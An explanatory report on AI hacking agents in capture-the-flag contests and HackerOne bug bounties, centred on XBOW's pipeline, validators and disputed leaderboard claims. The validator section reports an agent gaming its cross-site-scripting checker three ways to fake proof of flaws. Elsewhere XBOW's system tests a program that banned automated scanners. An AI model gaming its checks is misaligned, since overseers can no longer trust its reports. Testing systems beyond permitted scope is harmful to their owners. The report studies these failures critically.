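# AI agents in live bug-bounty programs and human hacking contests

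## Hacking contests, bug bounties and why AI systems entered them

People who break into computer systems with the owner's permission have two established places to show their skill, capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) and bug-bounty programs. In a CTF, teams solve problems to find secret strings, called flags, which they submit for points. A bug-bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems under published rules. Since 2024, companies and researchers have entered AI systems in both. The systems' rankings are now used as evidence of how well AI can hack, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of how contests and bounty programs keep score.

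### How a capture-the-flag contest works

CTFs began in the mid-1990s at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in the United States. In a simple invented example, a contest's board lists a problem called "Invoices", worth 200 points, with a link to a toy online shop. A player signs in as a guest, opens her only invoice and notices that the page's address ends in "invoice=57". She changes the 57 to 1. The server sends back the administrator's invoice because its code looks up any number it receives without checking who is asking. In the comments field she finds flag{check_who_is_asking}. She pastes the string into the contest's website, which compares it with the stored answer and credits her team, without anyone reading an explanation or judging her method.

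"Invoices" is a web problem. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, list five other usual categories:

- cryptography;
- forensics, which means recovering hidden data from files, memory or network traffic;
- reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code;
- "pwn", which means exploiting bugs in compiled programs to gain access or read protected data;
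- a miscellaneous group.

The mix of problem categories affects how an AI system scores. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes an April 2026 comparison of ten models in which miscellaneous problems were generally the easiest and pwn problems were consistently the hardest.

Most of the contests in the chapters that follow use the jeopardy format, in which teams solve separate problems from a board in any order. In the attack-defence format, teams attack each other's services while keeping their own running. Each team starts with identical flawed software, so a flaw that a team finds in its own copy can also be used to attack the others. LegitBS, which ran DEF CON's own contest at the time, explained in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) that a team could make itself safe by switching its service off, so the organisers have to keep checking that every service still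 answers ordinary requests. DEF CON's contest had a jeopardy qualifying round and, traditionally, an attack-defence final.

Jeopardy scoring sounds like simple addition, but many contests use dynamic scoring, in which a problem loses value as more teams solve it. CTFd, a widely used contest platform, introduced it because designers often misjudge how hard their own problems are. The formula in CTFd's *Dynamic Value* amounts to this:

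value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

Here "decay" is the number of solves at which a problem reaches its minimum value. A problem that starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, is worth 484 points after 10 solves, 400 after 25, and 100 from the 50th on. The drop applies to every team that solved the problem, including the first. An entry can therefore rank below a rival that solved fewer problems. Ten problems that 50 teams have each solved are worth 1,000 points in total, while three that only one team has solved are worth 1,500.

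Speed usually breaks ties. On CTFd, if two teams have the same score, the team that reached it first ranks higher. When several teams solve every challenge, their ranking shows only the order in which they finished.

### The life of a bug-bounty report

Suppose the shop with the insecure invoice page is a real business with a bug-bounty program. It hasn't hidden any flags. Its program page sets out the scope, which is the systems outsiders may test and the methods they may use. For example, they may test the website and the mobile app, but not the payment company's servers, and they may not use any attack that could knock the site offline. A researcher opens two accounts of her own, finds that each can read the other's invoices, and stops testing.

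She then has to write a report that persuades the program to act. HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs for other organisations, asks in its *Post-Submission Guide* for a specific title, numbered steps that reproduce the flaw, a proof of concept and an account of what an attacker could do with it. Her report starts as "new" and goes to triage, where analysts from HackerOne or the shop check whether it is real, not already reported and worth acting on. This typically takes two to four business days. The shop's own staff then confirm the impact, which takes roughly another four to ten days. If the analysts ask for more information and she does not reply within 30 days, the report closes automatically. If the flaw is confirmed, the report becomes "triaged" and the shop's engineers start on a fix. HackerOne gives about two weeks from submission as the typical time to payment.

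HackerOne's *Report States* lists the ways a report can close and explains how each affects the researcher's reputation score.

| Outcome | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The organisation has dealt with the flaw | +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported it earlier, or the organisation already knew | +2 to −5, depending on the original report |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
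| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw with security consequences | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

A duplicate may be a real flaw that someone else reported first. An informative report may describe a weakness that the company accepts, or one outside the program's scope. The share of reports that end as "resolved" is therefore a poor measure of how often the researcher was right. Even a triaged report is occasionally reclassified as duplicate or informative after further review. The number of finds credited to an AI system depends on which of these states are counted, which matters for XBOW, a company whose AI system filed reports on HackerOne.

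Some organisations instead run a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which accepts reports of flaws but pays no reward. According to HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP*, a VDP also has a stated scope and a "safe harbor" promise that the organisation will not take legal action against people who report what they find. VDPs can cover a wider range of systems than paid programs. They typically attract less attention because they do not pay, according to HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP*. Easy flaws can go unnoticed for longer when fewer people are looking, so finding a flaw in a VDP may be easier than finding one in a popular paid program.

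### The precedent of 2016

Machines played capture the flag well before language models could. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, an attack-defence contest for machines alone. Seven systems spent more than eight hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own, while their builders, according to Communications of the ACM, could not intervene. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize. It combined fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of varied input until it crashes, with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program follow a given path. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution with 33%. Brumley,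 ForAllSecure's chief executive, adds that symbolic execution often reached the promising section of code first, before fuzzing took over.

DEF CON's organisers then invited Mayhem to play against people and rebuilt their contest to make that possible. Every team had to upload its repairs and attacks to a central scoring system, through the same software interface that the machines had used. DARPA (2016) quoted its program manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any finish but last would be "shocking". Mayhem came last of the 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points in the official results, which include a scoring correction made after the event (LegitBS, 2016), compared with 73,368 for the team in 14th place and 113,555 for the winner, PPP.

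The gap to 14th place was small enough to leave what the result measured open to dispute. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days, and LegitBS also reported that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast that ForAllSecure produced, people from both teams recall that the contest's record of network traffic had sender and receiver swapped. The human players noticed and corrected for it. Mayhem could not detect the error, and Alex Rebert, one of its builders, spent a night of the contest fixing it by hand, so the entry was not wholly autonomous. The problems were also fewer and much harder than in the all-machine event. Yet Mayhem exploited one bug that PPP's players had found too annoying to pursue. Another team, Shellphish, used its own machine from the Cyber Grand Challenge alongside its human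 players and finished tenth. Rebert said of such hybrids that nobody could tell whether the people or the system deserved the credit.

### Agents, harnesses and kinds of entry

Mayhem could search only for the classes of flaw it had been programmed to find. The newer entrants are agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop, reading the results and choosing the next step. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to submit answers. In the invoice problem, the harness passes the model the problem's text and a list of available tools. The model requests the shop's page, and the harness fetches it. The model reads the address, requests invoice 1, finds a string in the format of a flag and calls the tool that submits it. On a harder problem the loop may run for hours, and the harness must also record what has already failed.

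*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, points out that any test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. The harness can make a large difference. In the April 2026 comparison that Shapira describes, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of 200 old contest problems in Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security tools, and 42.5% in the plainer Ubuntu. A harness can also run many copies of a model at once, each on a different problem. Another team might therefore get a better or worse contest result with the same model in a different harness.

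An autonomous entry gets no human help with the problems once the run has begun, though people may have spent months on the harness beforehand. In an AI-augmented team, people and agents work together under one team name. Scoreboards do not distinguish between the two kinds of entry. Xi and colleagues, who run an AI contest within the student security event CSAW, observe that flags alone cannot show whether a success came from the model, from human steering or from how the two divided the work. They required entrants to submit conversation logs or a record of the agent's steps, and they gave no points for a problem when the record showed a correct flag without the work leading to it. In contests without such a rule, outsiders depend largely on what entrants choose to publish.

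### Why evaluators wanted fresh problems and human opponents

Developers and researchers had been testing agents on CTF problems for some time, but mostly on old ones. A fixed test suite gives every model the same problems, so researchers can compare models from different years. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 professional-level problems from four past contests.

Old contest problems tend to have published solutions, so a model may have seen a test problem or its solution in training. This is called contamination, and it leaves evaluators unable to tell skill from recall. *CTFusion* (2026) argues that the older test suites have very probably ended up in training data because new models appear continuously. One study cited in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) counted 71 cases of memorisation.

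Fixed suites also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. According to Shapira, agents saturated InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level suite, in 2024, when one of them solved 81 of the 85 usable problems with up to five attempts at each. Cybench has since come close to saturation, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solving 92.9% at the first attempt. Live contests can avoid both difficulties. *CTFusion* counts hundreds of them a year, each with problems that nobody outside the organising team has seen.

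Some researchers also suspected that existing tests understated what models could do. Getting a model's best performance on a task is called elicitation, and AI developers and safety organisations usually do it in-house. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that some earlier evaluations had "dramatically underestimated" models' abilities. To address this, they and the research group Palisade Research opened contests to outside AI teams and offered prize money, so that many people would compete to get the most out of the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support to this concern, as outsiders with their own harnesses have reportedly drawn stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release testing had shown.

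Public contests also show how people score on the same problems, at no extra cost. Without that human baseline, a score of 60% on a test suite is hard to interpret. Anthropic gave this as a reason for entering Claude in seven competitions during 2025. It also valued the time limit, which left its staff no chance to improve the model between seeing the problems and answering them, and the human attackers in the defensive contests, who could adapt to whatever Claude did. The seven ranged from a contest aimed at high-school students to the qualifying round for DEF CON, so the same placing would indicate very different levels of skill in those two.

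## XBOW on HackerOne: how it worked and what its reports came to

In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The company that built it, also called XBOW, sells automated penetration tests, which are attacks that clients order on their own systems to find flaws before criminals do. Its founder, Oege de Moor, previously started GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Most of the evidence about the system's performance comes from the company, so any assessment depends largely on whether the company's figures are consistent with each other.

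### From practice problems to live websites

XBOW first tested the system on existing problems. *Introducing XBOW* (De Moor, 2024) reports that it solved 75% of 543 web-security exercises from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab. To check that the system was not repeating known solutions, XBOW also paid several penetration-testing firms to write new problems. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the company listed the kinds of flaw to cover and let the firms design the problems. They produced 104, each with a flag to capture, and the system solved 85%. Because it scored higher on the new problems than on the published ones, memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its results, though the new problems may have been easier.

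XBOW then gave the new set of 104 problems to five professional testers, ranging from junior to principal, who had 40 hours to solve as many as they could (De Moor, 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*). The principal tester, Federico Muttis, also scored 85%, or 88 problems. The staff tester, the next grade down, scored 59%. Together the five solved 87.5%, or 91 problems, only three more than Muttis solved alone. Muttis did best on the hardest problems, followed by the system, which beat all five testers on the easy and medium ones.

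The system needed 28 minutes, but this is hard to compare with the testers' 40 hours. Forty hours for 104 problems is about 23 minutes per problem, so the testers may have scored lower because they ran short of time. Software can also attack many applications at once, and de Moor gives no figure for the computing power the system used.

In November 2024 XBOW published the 104 problems with a canary string, a unique marker that lets AI developers find the text and keep it out of their training data. The set has since become less useful. 0sec (2026), a security vendor, found that 39 of the applications no longer build because the software packages they depend on have decayed. XBOW considers the set largely solved across the industry, according to *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN*, a page by another vendor, Penetrify.

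After the artificial problems, XBOW tested its agents on real software. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who builds agents at XBOW, explained the method at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 (*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt, 2025). His team listed about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It ranked them by popularity and other signs of real use, and had a language model judge which ones held a mature web application. The team then hid flags in copies of the chosen applications and attacked each copy 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. The agents could read the source code, which improved their results.

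This work led to 174 reports to the software's maintainers and left a backlog of about 650 issues. Just over half of the reports were about cross-site scripting. Dolan-Gavitt found that tracking down maintainers and sending them the reports was the hardest part to automate. XBOW's *Resource center* lists several early finds from November and December 2024, including a way around the login in Scoold and a file-download flaw in ZOO-Project.

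XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* acknowledges that other security professionals wanted to know how the system would do against live sites without the source code. Waisman (2025) notes in *XBOW on HackerOne* that open-source web applications also tend to be smaller and simpler than large production systems. HackerOne's programs offered thousands of live targets, with the owners' staff to judge the reports. The work on HackerOne overlapped with the earlier stages, although XBOW presents it as the last step in a sequence. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, Prins quotes the company as saying that it had submitted 65 reports since September 2024, 20 of them critical, and had reached 11th place in the US.

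### Choosing where to look

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a start-up could afford to attack, so XBOW built software around its system to choose among them.

Programs write their scope and policies for human readers, so XBOW first used language models to turn these rules into data, with some manual curation by its staff. This did not always work, and one program that did not allow "automatic scanners" removed XBOW.

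The software next expanded each permitted domain into its subdomains and scored the sites it found, so that XBOW could focus its computing on those most likely to yield worthwhile finds. XBOW lists signals including a site's appearance, firewalls and other protections, redirects, login forms, number of exposed pages or functions, and underlying technology. It does not say how the signals were weighted.

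Large organisations often keep many copies of one site for testing, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. To avoid attacking the same site repeatedly, XBOW grouped near-identical sites in two ways. It used SimHash to reduce each page's content to a short fingerprint. Similar pages get similar fingerprints, so software can find near-copies by counting the positions at which two fingerprints differ. XBOW also took a screenshot of each site with a headless browser, one that runs without a visible window, and compared the images in a similar way. It could then concentrate on one site in each group.

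The number of flaws XBOW reported therefore reflects its choice of targets as well as the system's skill at breaking in. Human bounty hunters choose their targets too, so this is part of the competition, but it means the count is not a success rate on any defined set of sites.

Once XBOW had chosen a site, a person gave the system the site's address and sometimes extra information such as login credentials. De Moor told CyberScoop, in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, that the system then worked alone. Each task had a time budget, and engineers treated a task that took more than 100 attempts as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

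Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, describes a more recent version of the design, in which a permanent coordinator divides the work among thousands of short-lived agents, each with one narrow objective. Every agent starts without the history of earlier attempts, so one agent's mistakes do not carry over to the next.

### Why XBOW does not let a model confirm its own findings

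Language models readily report flaws that do not exist. Dolan-Gavitt uses an example from medicine to explain why this is so damaging. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Of the 10,098 people who test positive, therefore, only 99, or about 1%, are sick.

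Security flaws are also rare. An agent may try thousands of inputs on a site, and nearly all will reveal no flaw, so even a model that is seldom wrong about a single input could produce far more false alarms than real finds. Dolan-Gavitt says that, in practice, asking a model whether a flaw is real gives a very high rate of false positives.

Letting the model run commands does not solve the problem, because it can misread the results. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent appeared to have obtained the password file from a target's server, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read the file on its own machine. A second model that only read the first one's account could judge whether it was plausible, but XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* points out that a plausible account is not proof of a vulnerability.

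XBOW uses a validator, a separate check that the flaw is real. Dolan-Gavitt recommends requiring the agent to supply evidence, which an ordinary program with no AI in it then tests. He acknowledges that this may change, since Google and OpenAI had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work.

When XBOW runs its own copy of an application, it can hide a long random string, called a flag, where no outsider should be able to read it, as in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. An agent that returns the flag has almost certainly found a flaw. XBOW cannot hide flags on a stranger's live site, so there it needs checks that work without the owner's help.

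### The cross-site-scripting validator

Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another person's browser as if it belonged to the site. It can happen when a site copies text from a visitor's request into a page without making it safe. For example, when a search page repeats the search term, the browser may run code that someone entered in place of a term.

XBOW's validator for this flaw works as follows:

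1. The agent supplies a web address that should make the target's page run a harmless script. If the flaw appears only after login, it also supplies the state of a logged-in browser.
2. The validator opens the address in a headless browser.
3. It watches for the script's effect, a dialog box containing a specified message.
4. It checks that the dialog box appeared on the target's own site.

The validator checks whether a real browser runs the script, so the model's confidence doesn't affect the result. But the validator is only as reliable as its programming, and Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways in which a model fooled it. First, the developers had forgotten to check what type of address the agent supplied, so the agent submitted one that contained the script itself, and the browser ran it even though the target had no flaw. Second, the developers had switched off the browser's same-origin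 policy, which stops one site's scripts from accessing another site's pages, and the model found that it could rewrite the browser's history. Third, because some firewalls block the command that opens a dialog box, the validator also accepted a message in the browser's developer console as proof, and the model found a way to produce one without a real flaw.

In June 2025 Dolan-Gavitt defended the reports in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, writing that exploits are "hard evidence that the LLM can't fake". The examples in his August talk show that this is true only if the validator has no loopholes.

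Other flaws need other evidence. Dolan-Gavitt's slides include these checks:

| Flaw | Evidence from the agent | What the validator does |
|---|---|---|
| Open redirect: a trusted site's link sends visitors to another site | A web address | Opens it and checks that it starts on the target's site and ends on a domain that XBOW chose |
| SQL injection: a visitor's input runs as a database command | Two requests that should make the database pause for one second and for five | Sends both again and measures the difference in time |
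| Cache poisoning: an attacker causes a site to store a faulty page and serve it to others | A normal request and an altered one | Sends the normal request ten times as a baseline, sends the altered one, then checks whether a normal request now returns the stored error |

XBOW's example of the timing check comes from its tests of Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises email and calendars. An agent suspected SQL injection because the server behaved oddly at login. The system then compared timed requests with inputs known to be safe, and reported the flaw only after the delays proved consistent.

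A stricter validator lets fewer errors through but misses more real flaws. For example, to test whether an agent can read any file on a server, XBOW can ask for one request that returns the system's password file. This is easy for the agent to supply, but the test is more likely to accept a false finding. XBOW can instead require a script that fetches whatever file the validator names. That is stronger evidence, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to produce a working script.

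Checking for a hidden flag doesn't rule out every false report. Many applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read every file on the device, so an agent's ability to read one is not a vulnerability. Flaws in an application's access rules are even harder to confirm automatically. In the invented shop whose customers could open one another's invoices, the server returned a normal page, and a program cannot detect the flaw unless it has been told that the invoice was private. XBOW can handle such cases by planting a secret in one user's account and asking an agent to reach it from another, but someone has to set this up by hand.

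Dolan-Gavitt promised "zero false positives" in the title of his talk, and Ziegler repeated the phrase in 2026. Other statements from the company are more modest. Dolan-Gavitt's slides describe some checks for live sites as heuristic, with somewhat more false positives. XBOW says some of its validators used a language model. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

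### One find, in a VPN portal

During one of the HackerOne runs, XBOW had its system search for cross-site scripting on what looked like a login page for GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that gives employees remote access to a company's network. *Breaking the Shield* (Muñoz, 2025) follows the attempt through the system's log.

The system found nothing useful on the login page. It then wrote a short program to look for other pages, using the model's existing knowledge of GlobalProtect's page names. Such recall would spoil a test on old CTF problems, but it was a legitimate advantage here. Muñoz thinks a human tester would have needed longer to collect the names.

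One of the pages returned only a brief message that no configuration was available. Muñoz, a security researcher at XBOW, admits that he would probably have moved on. The system tried a list of likely input names and found one whose value the server copied into its reply without making it safe. Its first scripts did not run, because the reply was in XML, a data format that browsers treat differently from an ordinary web page. After several more attempts, it found a form of script that the browser would run inside XML. It then found the same weakness in a second input on that page and in another page of the product.

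Palo Alto Networks released a filter to block the attack while it worked on a full fix. XBOW had its system test the filter, and the system found a way past it within minutes.

The find shows persistence and some ingenuity, but the flaw was not especially dangerous. Palo Alto Networks' public advisory, *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, credits XBOW with the discovery and rates the flaw low severity, or medium for customers who use an optional feature called Clientless VPN. The main risk was phishing, since an attacker could create a malicious link that appeared to belong to a company's own portal, though the victim still had to click on it.

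XBOW says the flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. A single flaw in a common product can appear in many organisations' systems, and XBOW does not say how many of its reports concerned this one. It may therefore have filed more reports than the number of distinct flaws it found.

### What became of the reports

XBOW had submitted "nearly 1,060" reports by the time it announced its first place in the US. It also listed their statuses, which give the shares below.

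| Status | Reports | Share of listed reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |
| **Total** | **1,044** | **100%** |

The listed reports add up to about 16 fewer than the stated total. XBOW does not explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall results.

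Programs had accepted 433 reports (41%) by resolving or triaging them. They had closed another 453 (43%) as duplicate, informative or not applicable. The remaining 158 were awaiting a decision. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to unpaid vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), which XBOW says acknowledged the flaws but did not resolve them.

The system's accuracy depends on which reports count as correct. Programs accepted 49% of the 886 reports with a decision. The figure rises to 72% if every duplicate was also a real flaw, and to 96% if every informative report also described something real, which leaves only the "not applicable" reports as errors. De Moor's false-positive rate of 0 to 10% is consistent with the most generous of these figures. All three figures cover only reports that remained after XBOW's staff had reviewed them, so they do not give the error rate of the system alone.

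XBOW says that many of the informative reports came from programs that exclude certain flaws, such as cache poisoning or weaknesses in another company's software. In those cases the system may have found a real flaw but failed to check the program's rules, which is part of a bounty hunter's job. Results also differed greatly between programs. A commenter on Hacker News looked up XBOW's profile and found that 22 of its 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid, compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T. Another commenter pointed out that AT&T's program covers fewer sites and has more exclusions.

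XBOW also published severity ratings for 885 reports from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were therefore critical or high. The company says that program owners assigned these ratings, but at least 452 of the rated reports had not been accepted, because programs had accepted only 433 reports in total, over a longer period. Even if every duplicate is counted among those 452, at least 244 others must have been informative, not applicable, undecided or among the few that XBOW left out of its list.

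One possible explanation is that a report can have a severity rating before anyone has accepted it. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires researchers to assign a severity when they submit a report, so some of the ratings may have been XBOW's own. In any case, the 54 critical ratings do not show that programs confirmed 54 critical flaws.

A stronger claim in the same announcement is wrong on XBOW's own figures. The company wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real, actionable issue. But owners had not decided on 158 of the reports, and another 245 had been closed as informative or not applicable. Together these make up 403 reports, or 39% of those listed, not counting any duplicates. XBOW may have meant that its own validators and staff had confirmed every report, which is what de Moor told CyberScoop, but that is weaker evidence than confirmation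 by the owner of the affected system.

The announcement also refers to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" that XBOW had reported across public and private programs, but it gives the number of submissions as nearly 1,060. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, a notice from Dolan-Gavitt's university, lists 285 vulnerabilities with no explanation of the count. The status list is the best of these sources because it separates accepted reports from submissions, so 433 accepted reports is the soundest figure for the system's achievement up to June 2025.

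### How autonomous the system was

People took part before and after each attack, although XBOW called its system "fully autonomous" and wrote that it "requires no human input". Beforehand, they helped turn the programs' rules into data, decided where to point the system and sometimes gave it login details. Afterward, XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission.

HackerOne required this last step. Prins, the platform's co-founder, set out rules for what he called "hackbots", under which human experts had to investigate, validate and confirm every potential flaw before submitting it. HackerOne's current code keeps this requirement and bars hackbots from operating "in a fully autonomous manner".

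It is unclear how much the reviewers contributed. Ziegler says that they checked the findings for compliance and took no part in discovering or exploiting the flaws. That would support XBOW's claim about the attacks themselves, but a compliance check alone sounds like less than HackerOne asked for. If the reviewers did validate each flaw, as the rules required, they may have removed errors that the automatic validators had missed. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, raises the possibility that the reviewers also picked out the more interesting findings.

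The number of findings that staff rejected would help show how much the published results depended on human review. XBOW's announcement does not include that number, which commenters on Hacker News asked for at the time. The reviewers' role was minor if they rejected 5% of the findings, but major if they rejected half.

XBOW's removal from the program that banned automatic scanners shows a limit that has little to do with hacking skill. Neither the language models nor the staff who curated the results acted on the ban in the program's rules, so XBOW ran tests that the owner had not permitted. A bounty hunter has to work out what may be attacked in every program, whereas the organisers of a CTF decide this for players in advance.

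The evidence supports a narrower claim than XBOW made. Once a person had chosen a target, the system could apparently find a flaw, exploit it and gather the proof without help, which is close to an autonomous entry by CTF standards. But the whole operation, from reading the rules to submitting the report, involved both software and people, so the HackerOne account belonged to an AI-augmented team.

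### Two first places, and why XBOW stopped competing

On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced that it ranked first in the US on HackerOne. TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation score was nearly 25% higher than that of the closest human competitor. The ranking is based on reputation points for reports, not on money earned. Critics objected to comparing a company with individuals.

On 18 August 2025 Waisman announced that XBOW had reached first place worldwide for the second quarter (April to June). This result and the earlier US ranking probably reflect much the same work. When Hacker News readers looked for proof of the US ranking in June, one linked to HackerOne's leaderboard for the same quarter, which lists each country separately. Programs were still reviewing many of XBOW's reports then, and later acceptances could have raised its score. Neither result was an all-time ranking, although Ziegler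 later wrote, without giving the period, that XBOW had reached first place on the global leaderboard.

In the August post, Waisman also said that XBOW would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. The company had wanted to know whether an autonomous system could match a human hacker, and it considered the question "decisively answered". It now wanted to test customers' software before release, where it believed the system would be most useful. It would still use HackerOne to test experimental features and get feedback from other researchers.

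There were also commercial reasons, since XBOW had little to gain from paying to stay at the top once it had got there. De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties had brought in less than the system cost to run. The ranking was worth more as publicity, and XBOW announced a $75 million funding round on the same day as its US first place.

In a March 2026 article, Ziegler still gives the number of submissions as 1,060, with no new breakdown of their outcomes. Ziegler also says that adding GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, more than doubled the agents' performance on both test problems and real targets. The published HackerOne record therefore describes a system built on older models, and XBOW has not released comparable outcomes for that system's successors.

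## What a bug-bounty ranking measures, and how programs have handled AI since

XBOW's two first-place rankings were based on reputation, the points total that HackerOne keeps for every account. Programs had accepted only 41% of the reports XBOW listed, and most of its reports in triage were for organisations that pay nothing. XBOW could rank first with this record because of how HackerOne awards points.

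### How reports turn into a rank

A new HackerOne account starts with 100 points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns 7 points as soon as a program triages it, before anyone has fixed the flaw. HackerOne takes the points back if the report later closes as anything other than resolved. An account also loses points for reports closed as not applicable or spam, but its total cannot fall below zero.

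A hunter who files a duplicate of someone else's report gets 2 points if the program later resolves the first report, but nothing if the program had already resolved it when the duplicate arrived. A hunter loses 5 points for filing a duplicate after the first report has become public, presumably because the hunter could have copied it. Duplicating a report that the program rejected as not applicable also loses the hunter 5 points.

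A bounty adds more points, and HackerOne sets the number by comparing the payment with the mean and standard deviation of the program's bounties.

| Size of the bounty | Extra points |
|---|---:|
| At least one standard deviation above the mean | +50 |
| Above the mean by less than that | +25 |
| At the mean, or up to one standard deviation below it | +15 |
| Lower still | +10 |

Suppose a small shop pays $200 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. A $300 bounty there earns 57 points, including 7 for acceptance. At a bank that pays $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $3,000, a $4,000 bounty earns only 22 points in total. A find earns more points if it stands out within its program, regardless of how hard the program is. In a new program, however, each of the first ten bounties earns 10 points until HackerOne has enough payments to recalculate.

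HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes a main board that ranks accounts by reputation over a chosen period. Users can filter it to show paid programs, unpaid vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), or both. A quarterly ranking excludes reputation earned in earlier years, so a newcomer that files a large batch of reports can overtake hunters with much longer records. National rankings work the same way but include only people who have selected a country in their profile, so "first in the US" means first among accounts that selected the US.

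### The points in XBOW's record

Applying HackerOne's current points to the outcomes that XBOW published in June 2025 gives a rough idea of where its reputation came from.

| Outcome | Reports | Points each | Points in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resolved | 130 | +7 | +910 |
| Triaged | 303 | +7 | +2,121 |
| Duplicate | 208 | −5 to +2 | −1,040 to +416 |
| Informative | 209 | 0 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5 | −180 |
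| New or pending | 158 | 0 so far | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,044** | | **+1,811 to +3,267** |

If the points from duplicates cancel out, the total is 2,851. This is not XBOW's actual score. The reports span more than one quarter, the rules may have changed since 2025, and some of the VDPs may have been "Essential" VDPs, whose reports earn no reputation. The calculation also leaves out bounties, because XBOW's list does not separate paid reports from unpaid ones. Bounties on 100 of the accepted reports would have added between 1,000 and 5,000 points.

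The triaged reports, whose flaws the programs had not yet fixed, account for 70% of the points for accepted work. Under the original scheme in HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a report earned its 7 points only when it was closed as resolved. That rule would have cut the total from 2,851 points to 730.

A hunter's point total depends much more on volume than on accuracy. XBOW averaged about 3.2 points for each report that received a decision. If its staff had caught all 36 of the "not applicable" reports before sending them, it would have gained 180 points, or 6%. Another 56 reports with the same mix of outcomes would have added as many points. A hypothetical hunter who files 100 reports, of which programs accept 95 and close 5 as informative, gets 665 points. This hunter averages more than twice as many points per report as XBOW but has less than a quarter of its total.

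Accuracy matters more to a hunter who is often wrong. If programs either accept a report or close it as not applicable, filing unpaid reports raises a hunter's point total on average only when more than 42% are accepted. For paid reports, which earn at least 17 points, the threshold is 23%. If a program closes weak reports as informative instead, the hunter loses no points, so any chance of acceptance makes filing worthwhile.

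HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard* gives accuracy more weight by multiplying reputation by two percentiles, one for "signal" and one for "impact". Signal roughly reflects how often a hunter's reports are valid, and impact how much they matter. As an example with invented percentiles, suppose an account with XBOW's 2,851 points stood at the 40th percentile for signal and the 50th for impact. Its score would be 2,851 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 570. The careful hunter with 665 points, at the 95th percentile on both, would score about 600 and rank higher. The choice of leaderboard can therefore reverse the order of two accounts without any change in their records.

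### Does a high rank mean a good hacker?

When XBOW announced its US ranking, one commenter on Hacker News praised its staff but called the claim to be the country's best bug hunter "a bit of a marketing gimmick". The commenter argued that bounty hunting largely rewards volume. Most programs pay little and do not attract the best researchers, who prefer to work on new attack techniques, widely used systems or lucrative consulting. An account can therefore climb by filing many reports where competition is weak. The co-founder of a company that sells mostly manual testing agreed, and added that vulnerability disclosure programs contain many easy flaws because nobody can make a living from them.

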